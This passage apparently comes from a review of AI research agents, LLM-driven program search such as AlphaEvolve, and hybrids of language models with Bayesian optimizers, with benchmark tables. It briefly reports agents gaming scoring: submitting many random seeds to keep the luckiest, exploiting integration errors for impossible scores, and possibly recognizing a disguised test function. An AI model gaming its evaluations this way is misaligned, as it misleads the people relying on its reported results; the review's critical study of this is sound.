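The two leaders were good at different tasks. Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search does well when many small edits help, but stalls when most edits fail and progress needs a different approach. On one privacy task, greedy search scored 0.575 and the Monte Carlo agent scored 0.011. On a task about learning from unlabelled images, greedy search scored 0.003, while every other agent scored at least 0.066.

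They then built an agent that starts greedily and branches out when its score stops improving. It scored 0.208. The idea is sensible, but the gain is small and was measured on the same 18 tasks that suggested the idea. On one task, the elaborate tree search had a standard deviation of 0.339 between its three rounds. A change that large on one task moves a round's average over 18 tasks by 0.019, more than the new agent's lead. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested another strong agent on the same benchmark and also found that the margins among the leaders were small relative to the random variation.

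### Where the first ideas come from

An agent whose first ideas are all similar explores little at the start, whatever its search policy. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) measured the variety of agents' first ideas in 11,000 runs on MLE-bench. The stronger language models planned an average of 3.5 different types of model in their first five ideas, and the weaker ones 2.8. Stronger models do many things better, so this doesn't show that variety helped. The team therefore told agents running DeepSeek R1 to come up with similar ideas, and their medal rates fell by 6.9 points with greedy search and 8.4 points with tree search. Reducing variety therefore hurt performance, but the experiment didn't test whether increasing it would help.

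The two versions of FML-bench differ on whether more varied solutions go with better results. The earlier *FML-bench* (2025), with eight tasks, found that agents with more varied solutions improved more. Zou and colleagues' later version, with 18 tasks, found a correlation of only 0.01 between a run's score and the variety of its programs. In that study, better scores were weakly associated with moving far from the starting code in a consistent direction.

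The type of task may explain why variety mattered on Kaggle. A Kaggle agent starts from scratch, and its first ideas determine which family of models it will spend the day refining. In FML-bench, the agent starts from working code that already uses a particular family of models.

Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested the starting ideas directly, on an open research problem. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. They worked in parallel and shared their findings and code. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it matched one trained on correct labels.

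In one condition of Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, each agent began with a different, deliberately vague research direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. In the other condition, the nine agents got no directions and soon converged on a few approaches, mostly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with assigned directions kept its approaches varied, improved faster and finished higher.

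The agents' best method recovered 0.97 of the gap, after 800 hours of combined agent time and at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers who spent seven days tuning four existing methods reached 0.23. Each condition had only one team of nine agents, so it is uncertain how much assigning directions helped. The agents could submit answers to the scoring system without limit, and some exploited this, for example by submitting many random seeds and keeping the luckiest. When the researchers applied one of the top methods to a production model, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise.

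People supplied the directions here, and one sentence for each was enough. This remedy for the narrow search seen in many of these studies takes little effort, but it requires several agents and someone who can name nine directions worth trying.

### Tuning the settings or changing the method

In a fixed search space, an agent differs from an optimizer only in how it chooses values. An agent that edits code can also replace the loss function or add a training stage, and that freedom is the main reason to use an agent for machine-learning research.

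Agents often don't use the freedom they are given. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four hours to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects, then trained a model from scratch with the edited code for up to 12 hours. A score of 0.1 matches the project's original algorithm, and 1 is a perfect result. Six systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 0.166 across various levels of reasoning effort.

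Another language model classified what each submission had changed. Of 263 submissions, 141 altered only how the run went, such as its length, its learning rate or which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, through its loss function, its training signal, its update rule or its data. These scored an average of 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so part of the difference in scores is due to the systems. Between the lowest and highest reasoning effort settings, the share of submissions with such changes rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score roughly doubled.

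Some of the largest gains came from redefining the task. One project shrinks a language model by removing weights in a single pass, which leaves it with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 53.4. One submission retrained the model after removing the weights and lowered its perplexity to about 13. The gain came from the retraining, which the original algorithm didn't include, and not from a better way of choosing weights to remove.

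The same question applies to autoresearch. Chi and colleagues describe its agents' edits as little different from tuning, which would explain why an agent free to change everything did about as well as TPE did with 14 settings. The agents may also gain little from new ideas that need longer than a five-minute run to show a benefit. In the dashcam campaign, the agents left their original search space once, to combine three backbones. They tried more than 50 versions, and the best ranked tenth.

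Editing code also creates more ways to fail. In the 24-hour comparison, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, wrote code that failed in 87% to 94% of its runs. Much stronger systems avoid most crashes, but in AI4AI-Bench, 124 of 290 attempts scored below the algorithm the project started with.

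## Program search: what the model adds and what the search adds

An agent that edits training code waits minutes or hours for each score, but in parts of mathematics a computer can score a candidate exactly in seconds. For example, a short program can check a proposed packing of circles in a square by confirming that no circles overlap and adding up their radii. Since 2023, researchers have built systems for such problems in which a language model rewrites programs thousands of times. These systems have separate parts, so researchers can remove one and see how much it contributed.

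### How the loop works

The user supplies a scoring program, a starting program and, if they like, some advice. The software then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier programs, often with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them in a prompt, usually with their scores.
3. The language model writes a changed version.
4. The software runs the new program, scores it and discards it if it fails.
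5. It adds the program and its score to the database.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), was the first system of this kind to become widely known. Its main test was the cap set problem, which in this case asks for the largest collection of eight-digit strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three strings add up to zero in every position, counting 3 as 0. There are 6,561 such strings and far too many possible collections to check them all, so FunSearch searched for a program that builds a large one. The researchers wrote a program that adds strings one at a time in order of priority and skips any that break the rule. The model rewrote only the function that sets the priorities, which at the start gave every string the same one. The search ended with a collection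 of 512 strings, larger than any found before.

Exploration in this design comes from the database and the number of trials, since nothing in it estimates uncertainty the way a Gaussian process does. FunSearch keeps several separate populations, called islands, and draws the programs for each prompt from a single island. Within an island it favors high-scoring and short programs, which is exploitation. Periodically it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. Keeping the islands separate gives an unusual idea some time to develop before it competes with the best programs. The published results took about a million model outputs.

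The successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), uses stronger models and needs only thousands of outputs. It edits whole files instead of one function. Its database combines islands with MAP-elites, a method that keeps the best program of each kind instead of only the best overall.

A model call costs far more than checking a packing, so an ordinary optimizer can test many more candidates for the same money. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) therefore had the model write search programs instead of solutions. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and may try millions of candidates. Most of the exploration then happens in ordinary code, while the model explores ways of searching. Programs that make large jumps tend to do well early in a run, and those that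 make fine adjustments tend to do well later.

### Results against earlier methods

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. A larger study by Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, covered 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved 23 of them, mostly by small amounts, and matched 36. It fell short on the other eight. Some of the matched results can't be improved, because mathematicians have already proved them optimal.

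The earlier records came from serious work. For matrix multiplication, researchers had used specialized numerical solvers, reinforcement learning and custom search programs.

| Problem | Best earlier result | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications needed for two 4×4 matrices (fewer is better) | 49 | 48 |
| Multiplications needed for a 3×4 and a 4×7 matrix (fewer is better) | 66 | 63 |
| Spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 |
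| First autocorrelation bound (lower is better) | 1.5099 | 1.5032 |
| Difference bases bound (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |

On a related autocorrelation problem, where higher is better, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in a quick run. Two mathematicians, Boyer and Li, then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, a conventional technique. When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also used gradient-based methods and reached 0.961. So a record set by program search may reflect more time spent on a neglected problem as well as a better method. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while the team needed a day or two for each.

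In one result from 2026, five mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve for large values of a quantity that measures the complexity of certain networks of permutations. After an overnight run, it returned a program of about 50 lines, which simplified to about five lines when the number of permuted items was a power of two. The mathematicians studied the short version and found that the networks contained large hypercubes, which nobody had been looking for. In May, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve had also helped solve problems posed by Paul Erdős and had improved bounds for Ramsey numbers and the travelling salesman problem.

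### Knowledge from the model and from people

A model's prior knowledge shapes every edit, and a better model makes better edits. On the first autocorrelation problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one to beat the earlier record. It still cost less, a few dollars in total, because its output was about a thirtieth of the price. On a harder problem, constructing Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions. Runs that mixed in some cheap models sometimes beat runs that used only the best models, perhaps because weaker models produce different ideas.

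People supply a good deal of knowledge too. On difference bases, AlphaEvolve beat the old record only after the researchers showed it code for a known construction. On one version of the Nikodym problem, it improved as soon as they told it that a better solution existed, without describing that solution. Georgiev and colleagues report that experts in a problem's field always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than non-experts did. Setting up a problem took the team a few hours at most on average, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

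In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, on packing 26 circles in a square. With the standard prompt, which includes expert hints, it reached the best published result in all three runs. Without the hints, it did so in one of three. Six runs are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but they show why comparing systems that use different prompts is unreliable.

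The human decision about where to search mattered more than the search method on a problem called the uncertainty inequality, where lower values are better. AlphaEvolve had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions. Every method they tried then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

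### Removing the evolution

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's parts by removing them one at a time on matrix multiplication and the sphere problem. The version without evolution, which gave the model the same starting program every time, did worse than the full system on both problems. The version without background information in the prompt also did worse on both. The team published only curves of a combined score, averaged over three runs per version, so it is hard to say how much each part would matter elsewhere.

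Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*. They tested nine language models on four problems, including packing items into bins and planning routes. Asking GPT-3.5 for new programs up to 100,000 times gave worse results on average than a basic greedy loop, like the one in autoresearch, that used 500 requests. Stronger models didn't close the gap. With 10,000 requests and no loop, the best programs from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were 4.4% and 4.6% short of the best known results, no better than those from a small open model.

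The more elaborate systems, including FunSearch, had no consistent advantage over the basic loop. None was best on all four problems, and the basic loop was competitive on three.

Gideoni and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and a tighter budget of $20 per problem, testing ShinkaEvolve against two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Independent sampling generates many programs with Gemini 2.5 Pro and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates programs in batches. The prompt for each later batch includes a few earlier programs that ran, chosen at random regardless of score. The table gives five of the nine problems. Higher scores are better except for the autocorrelation bound.

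| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spheres in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| First autocorrelation bound | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |

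Gideoni and colleagues report that independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Each method tied on two problems, so independent sampling won two and lost five, while sequential sampling won four and lost three. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so sequential sampling looks about equal to it and independent sampling probably a little worse. AlphaEvolve did far better than all three on the sphere problem, but it had more expert knowledge, and its budget was unknown and probably much larger.

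In machine-learning competitions, the gap between the simple methods was wider. Sequential sampling matched or beat the agent AIDE in six of ten competitions, and independent sampling did so in only two. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

These results suggest that letting the model see earlier programs often helps, but carefully choosing which ones it sees adds little at these budgets. They also help explain the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues, whose models in 2024 wrote one short function inside a fixed program. A 2025 model can write a complete optimizer on its first attempt, and that optimizer then does much of the searching. Elaborate designs could still do better with larger budgets, although Gideoni and colleagues cite later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple pipeline, run at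 hundreds of dollars per experiment, was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs. As evidence for elaborate designs, *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open island-based system that beat ShinkaEvolve and another open system on six of nine problems with matched budgets.

### What the edits change

The best score at the end of a run doesn't show whether the model found a new method or tuned an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 steps each, from four systems and 16 tasks.

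The most common edits changed numerical settings. Edits that changed the program's structure were rarer but improved the score more often. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines deleted earlier from the same family of programs, usually about five steps before. Some of these may be routine lines that appear in any program, but the share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. On the mathematical problems, the final best program was typically six edits away from the starting program, so most of the 100 steps went to branches that did not lead to it. Some of that is a normal part of exploration, but restoring deleted code provides no new information unless the surrounding program has changed.

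Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of search runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numerical settings with 24 trials of Bayesian optimization. This improved 22 of 36 programs. The tuned program was at least as good as the best program from the whole run in 13 of the 15 cases where they compared the two. In one run, 100 steps of evolution reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886. On these problems the language model was useful for writing the program's structure, but a conventional optimizer could make most of the later improvements with fewer trials.

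Rerunning the prompts behind 36 of the improvements, ten times each, almost never produced the same program, and the new programs typically scored about three-quarters as high as the originals. Improvements therefore depend partly on luck, which is a good reason to make many attempts when each attempt takes little compute.

### Why cheap, exact scores matter

Suppose one proposal in 500 beats the best result so far. A program search that scores 10,000 proposals will find about 20 improvements, while a laboratory that can run 60 tests has an 11% chance of finding at least one. Program search can therefore work with a model whose proposals are nearly all bad. A laboratory needs good proposals from the start, so prior knowledge and the choice of each test matter much more in the laboratory.

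Exact scores also matter because they remove the risk of picking a candidate that scored well by luck. With noisy scores, that risk grows with the number of candidates tested.

Gideoni and colleagues found that noisy test scores can mislead program search when they used it to design scaffolds, sequences of language-model calls that answer competition mathematics questions. Each scaffold cost roughly $1 to $10 to test, and its score varied from one test to the next. ShinkaEvolve, another system and independent sampling all selected scaffolds that lost more than ten points of accuracy on new questions. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer lost only about five points and did better on the new questions than any of the selected scaffolds. When the researchers tested the scaffolds ten times each, ShinkaEvolve's beat the one from independent sampling 49% of the time.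 Retesting the most promising scaffolds before choosing helped independent sampling find a better one.

A fast scorer also has to be correct. In their first attempt at one problem, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and it always ended up with highly irregular ones that got impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in the numerical integration.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), a review by Ada Fang, Marinka Zitnik and colleagues, describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. Novikov and colleagues put problems that need manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope. A good simulator can take the place of a real test. AlphaEvolve improved the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres by testing candidates on a simulator built from past workloads. Google then measured the rule in use and found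 that it recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Few chemists have a simulator that accurate for a new reaction. Chemists could instead score programs or recipes with a surrogate model fitted to a few dozen measurements, but a search that tries thousands of candidates would probably find the surrogate's errors as easily as AlphaEvolve found the errors in the integration.

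## Pairing a language model with a statistical optimizer

A laboratory that can run only a few dozen tests needs good first guesses and a reliable way to learn from the results. Language models tend to make better first guesses, while statistical optimizers tend to learn better from the results. Brunzema and colleagues, who built the agent Sara, saw the weakness of each approach in a simulated Buchwald–Hartwig reaction with a limit of 40 experiments. Ax, a widely used Bayesian optimization package, had no description of the reaction. It was slow to find conditions under which the reaction works and ended 7 points short of the best possible yield. LLAMBO, run here as a language model that proposes each experiment directly, had a description and started well, but it stalled and ended 39 points short.

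A hybrid system uses a language model and a statistical optimizer together to choose experiments. The model supplies knowledge and the optimizer tracks uncertainty, so the search should start as well as LLAMBO and finish at least as well as Ax. Hybrids differ mainly in what the model contributes and which component makes the final choice.

### Naming places to look

In LLMNN, about the simplest hybrid possible, a language model names promising genes and a program tests their nearest neighbours. Gupta and colleagues had the model name five genes, called centres, in each round and divided the 128 tests equally among them. The program measures closeness but has no surrogate model, so nothing in the loop estimates uncertainty.

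The table gives the average number of hits in 640 tests. In the second column, Claude 4 Sonnet chose the genes itself, with a tool for looking up similar ones. In the last column, a program picked the centres at random.

| Screen | Linear UCB | Claude 4 Sonnet choosing genes | LLMNN with Claude 4 Sonnet | LLMNN with random centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 110 | 65 | 179 | 76 |
| IFNG | 98 | 84 | 95 | 54 |
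| Carnevale | 51 | 39 | 68 | 45 |
| Sanchez | 75 | 46 | 64 | 37 |
| Sanchez Down | 87 | 60 | 47 | 29 |

When Claude named only the centres, it found many more hits on IL2, Carnevale and Sanchez, slightly more on IFNG and fewer on Sanchez Down. Randomly chosen centres led to about half as many hits as Claude's. Across the five screens, LLMNN averaged 91 hits and Linear UCB 84, but this lead comes entirely from IL2, whose hits include many related ribosome genes. On the other four screens, LLMNN averaged 69 and Linear UCB 78.

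Even choosing centres at random found more hits than choosing genes at random, which averaged 30. The neighbours of a random gene should be no better than random genes, so some genes that are often hits probably have descriptors similar to those of many other genes. Part of LLMNN's success therefore comes from the descriptors rather than the model.

With this division of labour, the size of the model also hardly mattered. LLMNN averaged 87 hits when the small Llama-3.1 8B named the centres, but the same model found only 45 when it chose the genes itself.

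On molecules, where similar structures don't always have similar properties, Linear UCB found 283 hits on the largest of three datasets, while LLMNN found 173. Gupta and colleagues point out that LLMNN gives a poor centre as many tests as a good one. They suggest using a Gaussian process to estimate which centres should get more tests. This would also account for uncertainty, which LLMNN doesn't currently do.

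BORA, a system from the University of Liverpool, leaves most choices to a Gaussian process and calls the model only when the search stalls. Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)*, set out the rule. The model suggests the starting points, and ordinary Bayesian optimization takes over. A stall means that the best result has barely improved for a set number of steps, initially 4 for a problem with four variables and 8 for one with fifteen. When that happens, the program averages the surrogate's uncertainty over a fixed set of random points and compares it with the highest uncertainty recorded so far at any of them:

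- Above 50% of that maximum, the model proposes new points itself.
- Between 30% and 50%, the acquisition function supplies five candidates and the model picks two.
- Below 30%, Bayesian optimization continues alone.

The model therefore has the most influence when the surrogate has the least data. Calling the model only at stalls also keeps the cost down. BORA keeps a trust score and calls the model again after a shorter stall if its suggestions do well, or after a longer one if they do badly.

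Cissé and colleagues report substantial gains on four experimental tasks, in fields such as materials chemistry, solar energy and farming. But they set the 50% and 30% limits by trial and error, and these may not suit larger problems. With many variables, a few dozen tests leave most of the space uncertain, so the average might never fall below 30%, and the model would then intervene at every stall.

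### Predictions in place of experiments

Asking a language model to predict a yield costs far less than measuring one. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LABO*, treat the model as a cheap instrument with errors that a statistical program can learn. They assume that

real result = ρ × model's prediction + error

where ρ is a scaling factor fitted to the candidates that have both a prediction and a measurement. One Gaussian process describes the model's predictions across the search space, and another describes the error. Each has its own uncertainty, σ_L for the predictions and σ_δ for the error. When the acquisition function picks a candidate, the program asks the model for a prediction and then calculates the share of the total uncertainty that comes from the error:

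p = σ_δ² ÷ (ρ²σ_L² + σ_δ²)

If p is above 0.75, the laboratory runs the experiment. Otherwise the program adds only the model's prediction to its data. Three invented candidates, with ρ = 1 and uncertainties in points of yield, show how this rule works.

| σ_L, predictions | σ_δ, error | p | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.80 | run the experiment |
| 5 | 6 | 0.59 | use the prediction |
| 20 | 20 | 0.50 | use the prediction |

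The last candidate is the most uncertain of the three, but the gate doesn't send it to the laboratory because half of its uncertainty is about what the model would predict in that region. More predictions can reduce that half with little compute, while only an experiment can reduce the uncertainty about the model's error.

Chen and colleagues tested LABO on six tasks, from designing porous materials that separate xenon from krypton to choosing the ingredients of a healthy sandwich. Each campaign began with three experiments that the model suggested and 50 predictions spread over the search space. The main model was Intern-S1, which has extra training on scientific text. Averaged over five runs, LABO outperformed ordinary Bayesian optimization and three other language-model methods on all six tasks. On a further task with 86 variables, the search for a high-temperature superconductor, LABO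 reached 91 kelvin and ordinary Bayesian optimization reached 58.

In one control on the xenon task, ordinary Bayesian optimization still did worse than LABO when both started from the same three experiments, so LABO's advantage did not come only from its starting points. In another, Chen and colleagues replaced the model's predictions with random numbers. LABO became slower and ended with a worse result, so the predictions were informative.

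They also estimated the savings, assuming that a prediction costs $1 and an experiment $100. LABO needed 8 experiments and 164 predictions ($964) to match what ordinary Bayesian optimization achieved with 60 experiments ($6,000). The comparison covers only one task and one basic version of Bayesian optimization, so a different optimizer could change that ratio a good deal.

Chen and colleagues chose the 0.75 limit after comparing six values on two of their six tasks. On the xenon task, a limit of 0.60 gave clearly worse results, but the differences among 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85 could have been due to chance, so the method doesn't need a precise setting.

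### Separating strategy from candidates

In Bayesian optimization, the acquisition function sets the balance between exploration and exploitation, and a separate routine finds the candidate with the highest score. A language model that answers one prompt has to do both jobs at once. Almasi, Carbonati and Anahideh (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization*, gave the jobs to two language-model agents. A strategy agent reads the history and divides 100% of the weight among four aims:

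- staying close to the best settings so far
- trying unexplored regions
- spreading the trials evenly
- learning how the settings affect the result

A generation agent then receives the weights and proposes the next settings.

Both agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, and each search had 30 trials. The pair was steadier than a single agent on all three test problems. It was competitive with standard acquisition functions at tuning a machine-learning model and came close to them at controlling a robot that pushes objects. It was clearly slower than they were on the Rosenbrock function, a long curved valley with a nearly flat floor.

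The recorded weights show why. The strategy agent treated slow progress along the valley as a stall and shifted weight toward exploration, but progress there is slow even for a good search. An agent can't easily tell from a single stream of results whether it is stuck or merely moving slowly, and BORA's stall rule could make the same mistake.

This system has no surrogate model, so it is a hybrid only in how it divides the work. Its prompts describe the four aims in words, and the generation agent must turn a weight such as 25% into coordinates without calculating a score. That may be why it lacked the fine numerical adjustment that the Rosenbrock function requires. The written weights still let a researcher read the agent's strategy at every step.

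### Centaur

Ferreira and colleagues built Centaur, the hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model that had the best score in their 24-hour comparison on Karpathy's training code. They chose CMA-ES because a short prompt can describe its whole internal state. The mean μ, the centre of its Gaussian cloud, is an actual configuration, the step size σ is one number, and the covariance matrix C shows which settings tend to vary together. The algorithm repeats these steps until the time runs out:

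1. CMA-ES proposes a configuration.
2. With a probability of 30%, the program sends the language model the proposal, along with μ, σ and C, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. The prompt advises staying near the mean if σ is small and drawing on knowledge of neural networks if σ is large. The model returns a configuration, which replaces the proposal.
3. The program trains the network for five minutes and records the score.
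4. CMA-ES updates μ, σ and C from the result, whoever chose the configuration.

Qwen3.5-27B changed CMA-ES's proposal every time, and the 0.8B version changed it 95% of the time. In one case, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143 and an attention pattern that uses a lot of memory. The model changed the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, which are powers of two and suit the hardware, and chose a pattern that uses less memory. This configuration got the best score of the run so far.

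The table gives the average best score over three runs, where lower is better.

| Method | Best score, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| CMA-ES alone | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Centaur, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.9766 ± 0.0008 |
| Centaur, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 |
| Centaur, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9767 ± 0.0013 |
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |

With the 27B model, Centaur beat CMA-ES by 0.0022, about one standard error, so chance could explain the difference. With Opus 4.6, it beat TPE by 0.0029, or 2.2 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three runs each. Centaur's scores varied much less between runs than those of CMA-ES, whose three runs ranged from 0.9741 to 0.9829. If that holds up, the language model may mainly help by improving runs that would otherwise score poorly.

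In one run by Ferreira and colleagues, the language model chose 88 of the 275 configurations and produced 6 of the 24 new best scores. They cite the model's share of the improvements as evidence that it adds something, but only 7% of its configurations set a new best score, compared with 10% of those CMA-ES chose. The model's proposals were therefore no better than the optimizer's in that run, though they may have helped indirectly by moving CMA-ES's sampling distribution to a better region.

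Varying the model's share of the trials gives clearer evidence, although most of these scores come from only two runs.

| Share of trials chosen by the model | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9744 | 0.9758 |
| 20% | 0.9748 | 0.9748 |
| 30% | 0.9766 | 0.9763 |
| 50% | 0.9768 | 0.9746 |
| 80% | 0.9849 | 0.9902 |

Performance changes little when the language model proposes between 10% and 50% of the trials. At 80%, the hybrid with the larger model scores well below CMA-ES alone, and about the same as that model did when it tuned the same settings without an optimizer. The distribution CMA-ES samples from probably shrinks around the model's proposals, which tend to lie close together. Even at 30%, consecutive trials were closer together than with CMA-ES alone (0.34 compared with 0.58).

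The experiments don't show which part of Centaur helps. Ferreira and colleagues did not test a version in which the model gets the trial history but not μ, σ and C, or one in which a simple program rounds the proposals and nudges them toward the best configurations. The second test is worth running because a model with only 0.8B parameters did as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Centaur scored better with Opus 4.6, which suggests that knowledge also helps when the model has enough of it.

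### Sara

In Centaur, a fixed rule decides when the language model acts. Brunzema and colleagues reversed this with Sara, introduced in July 2026, in which the language model controls a Bayesian optimization toolkit called lenz and decides when to use it. A campaign starts with the agent reading the task and defining the variables, their ranges and the goal. It can then run any number of commands before each experiment, without using up the budget:

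- It can ask the surrogate for a prediction and an uncertainty at any candidate, or check how well the surrogate fits the data.
- It can request suggestions from the whole space, from a narrower region or from the neighbourhood of the best result.
- It can change the search bounds, the acquisition function, the constraints or the goal itself.

The agent then chooses an experiment, which may be the toolkit's suggestion, a modified version of it, or something else. The toolkit logs every result and rebuilds the surrogate from the log at each request, so changing the bounds or goal never discards data.

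The agent needed firm instructions to use this freedom. When the prompt did not say that it was responsible for the decisions, it sometimes accepted every suggestion, which turned the system into ordinary Bayesian optimization. It also tended to write a loop that ran many experiments without checking the results between them. The final prompt tells it to state, before each experiment, what it believes and what it expects to learn. This reduced the looping but did not end it.

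Brunzema and colleagues ran each method ten times. The table gives the median gap between the best result found and the best possible one, so lower is better. The gaps are in points of yield for the reactions and points of accuracy for the networks. The agents received a description of every task except the mathematical functions.

| Task and budget | Ax | LLAMBO | Centaur | Sara, Claude Opus 4.8 | Sara, GPT-5.5 |
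|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann function, 6 variables, 100 trials | 0.012 | 1.08 | 0.28 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Ackley function, 10 variables, 150 trials | 4.3 | 17.4 | 11.7 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Ackley function, 20 variables, 200 trials | 6.5 | 17.7 | 15.1 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| Suzuki reaction, 40 trials | 1.3 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Heck reaction, 40 trials | 2.3 | 24.6 | 39.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, 40 trials | 7.4 | 38.8 | 66.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
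| Grignard reaction, 40 trials | 7.0 | 36.6 | 22.5 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Tuning a network, Airlines data, 80 trials | 1.30 | 1.21 | 2.78 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Tuning a network, Covertype data, 80 trials | 3.63 | 3.38 | 9.36 | 3.50 | 3.41 |
| Tuning a network, Dionis data, 80 trials | 3.01 | 4.95 | 15.57 | 2.60 | 2.42 |

Without a description, Sara with Opus 4.8 did about as well as Ax, so putting an agent in charge of the toolkit did not increase the number of experiments needed. On the 20-variable Ackley function, a quarter of GPT-5.5's runs ended within 0.006 of the minimum, which is too good for ordinary search. GPT-5.5 may have recognized the disguised function from its results, as Opus 4.8 sometimes did when it had no access to the surrogate.

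When given a description, Sara started faster than Ax and finished closer to the best yield on all four reactions. It reached good conditions about as early as LLAMBO, then used the surrogate to refine them. Without one, Sara converged about as fast as Ax, so its early lead came from the description.

The reactions are simulated with formulas that Brunzema and colleagues wrote. Each formula multiplies six factors, one for each variable, such as temperature or the share of water in the solvent, and each factor peaks at a particular value of its variable. If all six factors are at half their maximum, the yield is less than 2% of the maximum. Yields are therefore close to zero across most of the search space, and an optimizer without prior knowledge has almost nothing to learn from until it comes near the peak. A hint such as "anhydrous conditions" immediately puts the water factor near its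 peak.

These formulas follow textbook chemistry, so textbook knowledge is an advantage on them. The network tasks are a better guide to practice because they use records of real training runs, and on those tasks Sara with Opus 4.8 gained at most 0.4 points over Ax. LLAMBO, which has no surrogate, did slightly better than that version of Sara on one of the three. On chemistry and biology tables, Akke and colleagues found that giving an agent a statistical tool made no reliable difference to its score. Sara's large gains on the reactions probably reflect how well the descriptions matched the formulas.

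In the Buchwald–Hartwig campaigns, Sara could reconfigure the search but rarely made lasting changes to the bounds or the acquisition function. It mostly asked for suggestions within a narrow region and later around the best result. The ability to reconfigure the search may be most useful when the goal changes. In one demonstration, the agent was minimizing a network's error under a limit on computing power when the researchers asked it to map the trade-off between the two. It rewrote the problem and kept all its earlier results. A person could do the same by hand in standard software, so the gain is convenience, and the demonstration did not compare the agent with another method.

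Brunzema and colleagues replaced Opus 4.8 with the weaker Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Haiku fell behind on the ten-variable Ackley function, which requires competent use of the toolkit, but the gaps were smaller on the tuning and reaction tasks, where a good start matters more. GPT-5.5 had a lower final median than Opus 4.8 on all ten tasks in the table, though it used more tokens. The amount of reasoning made little difference. On the Heck reaction, the agent started better with reasoning switched off, although the prompt still required it to write a reason for each experiment.

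### Rivals that the authors set up

Most of the evidence for hybrids comes from the groups that built them, and those groups also configured the competing methods, which can greatly affect the results. Centaur, for example, led every method in its designers' own comparison but trailed Ax on every problem where Brunzema and colleagues ran it. On two of the network tasks, it did worse than evenly spread points.

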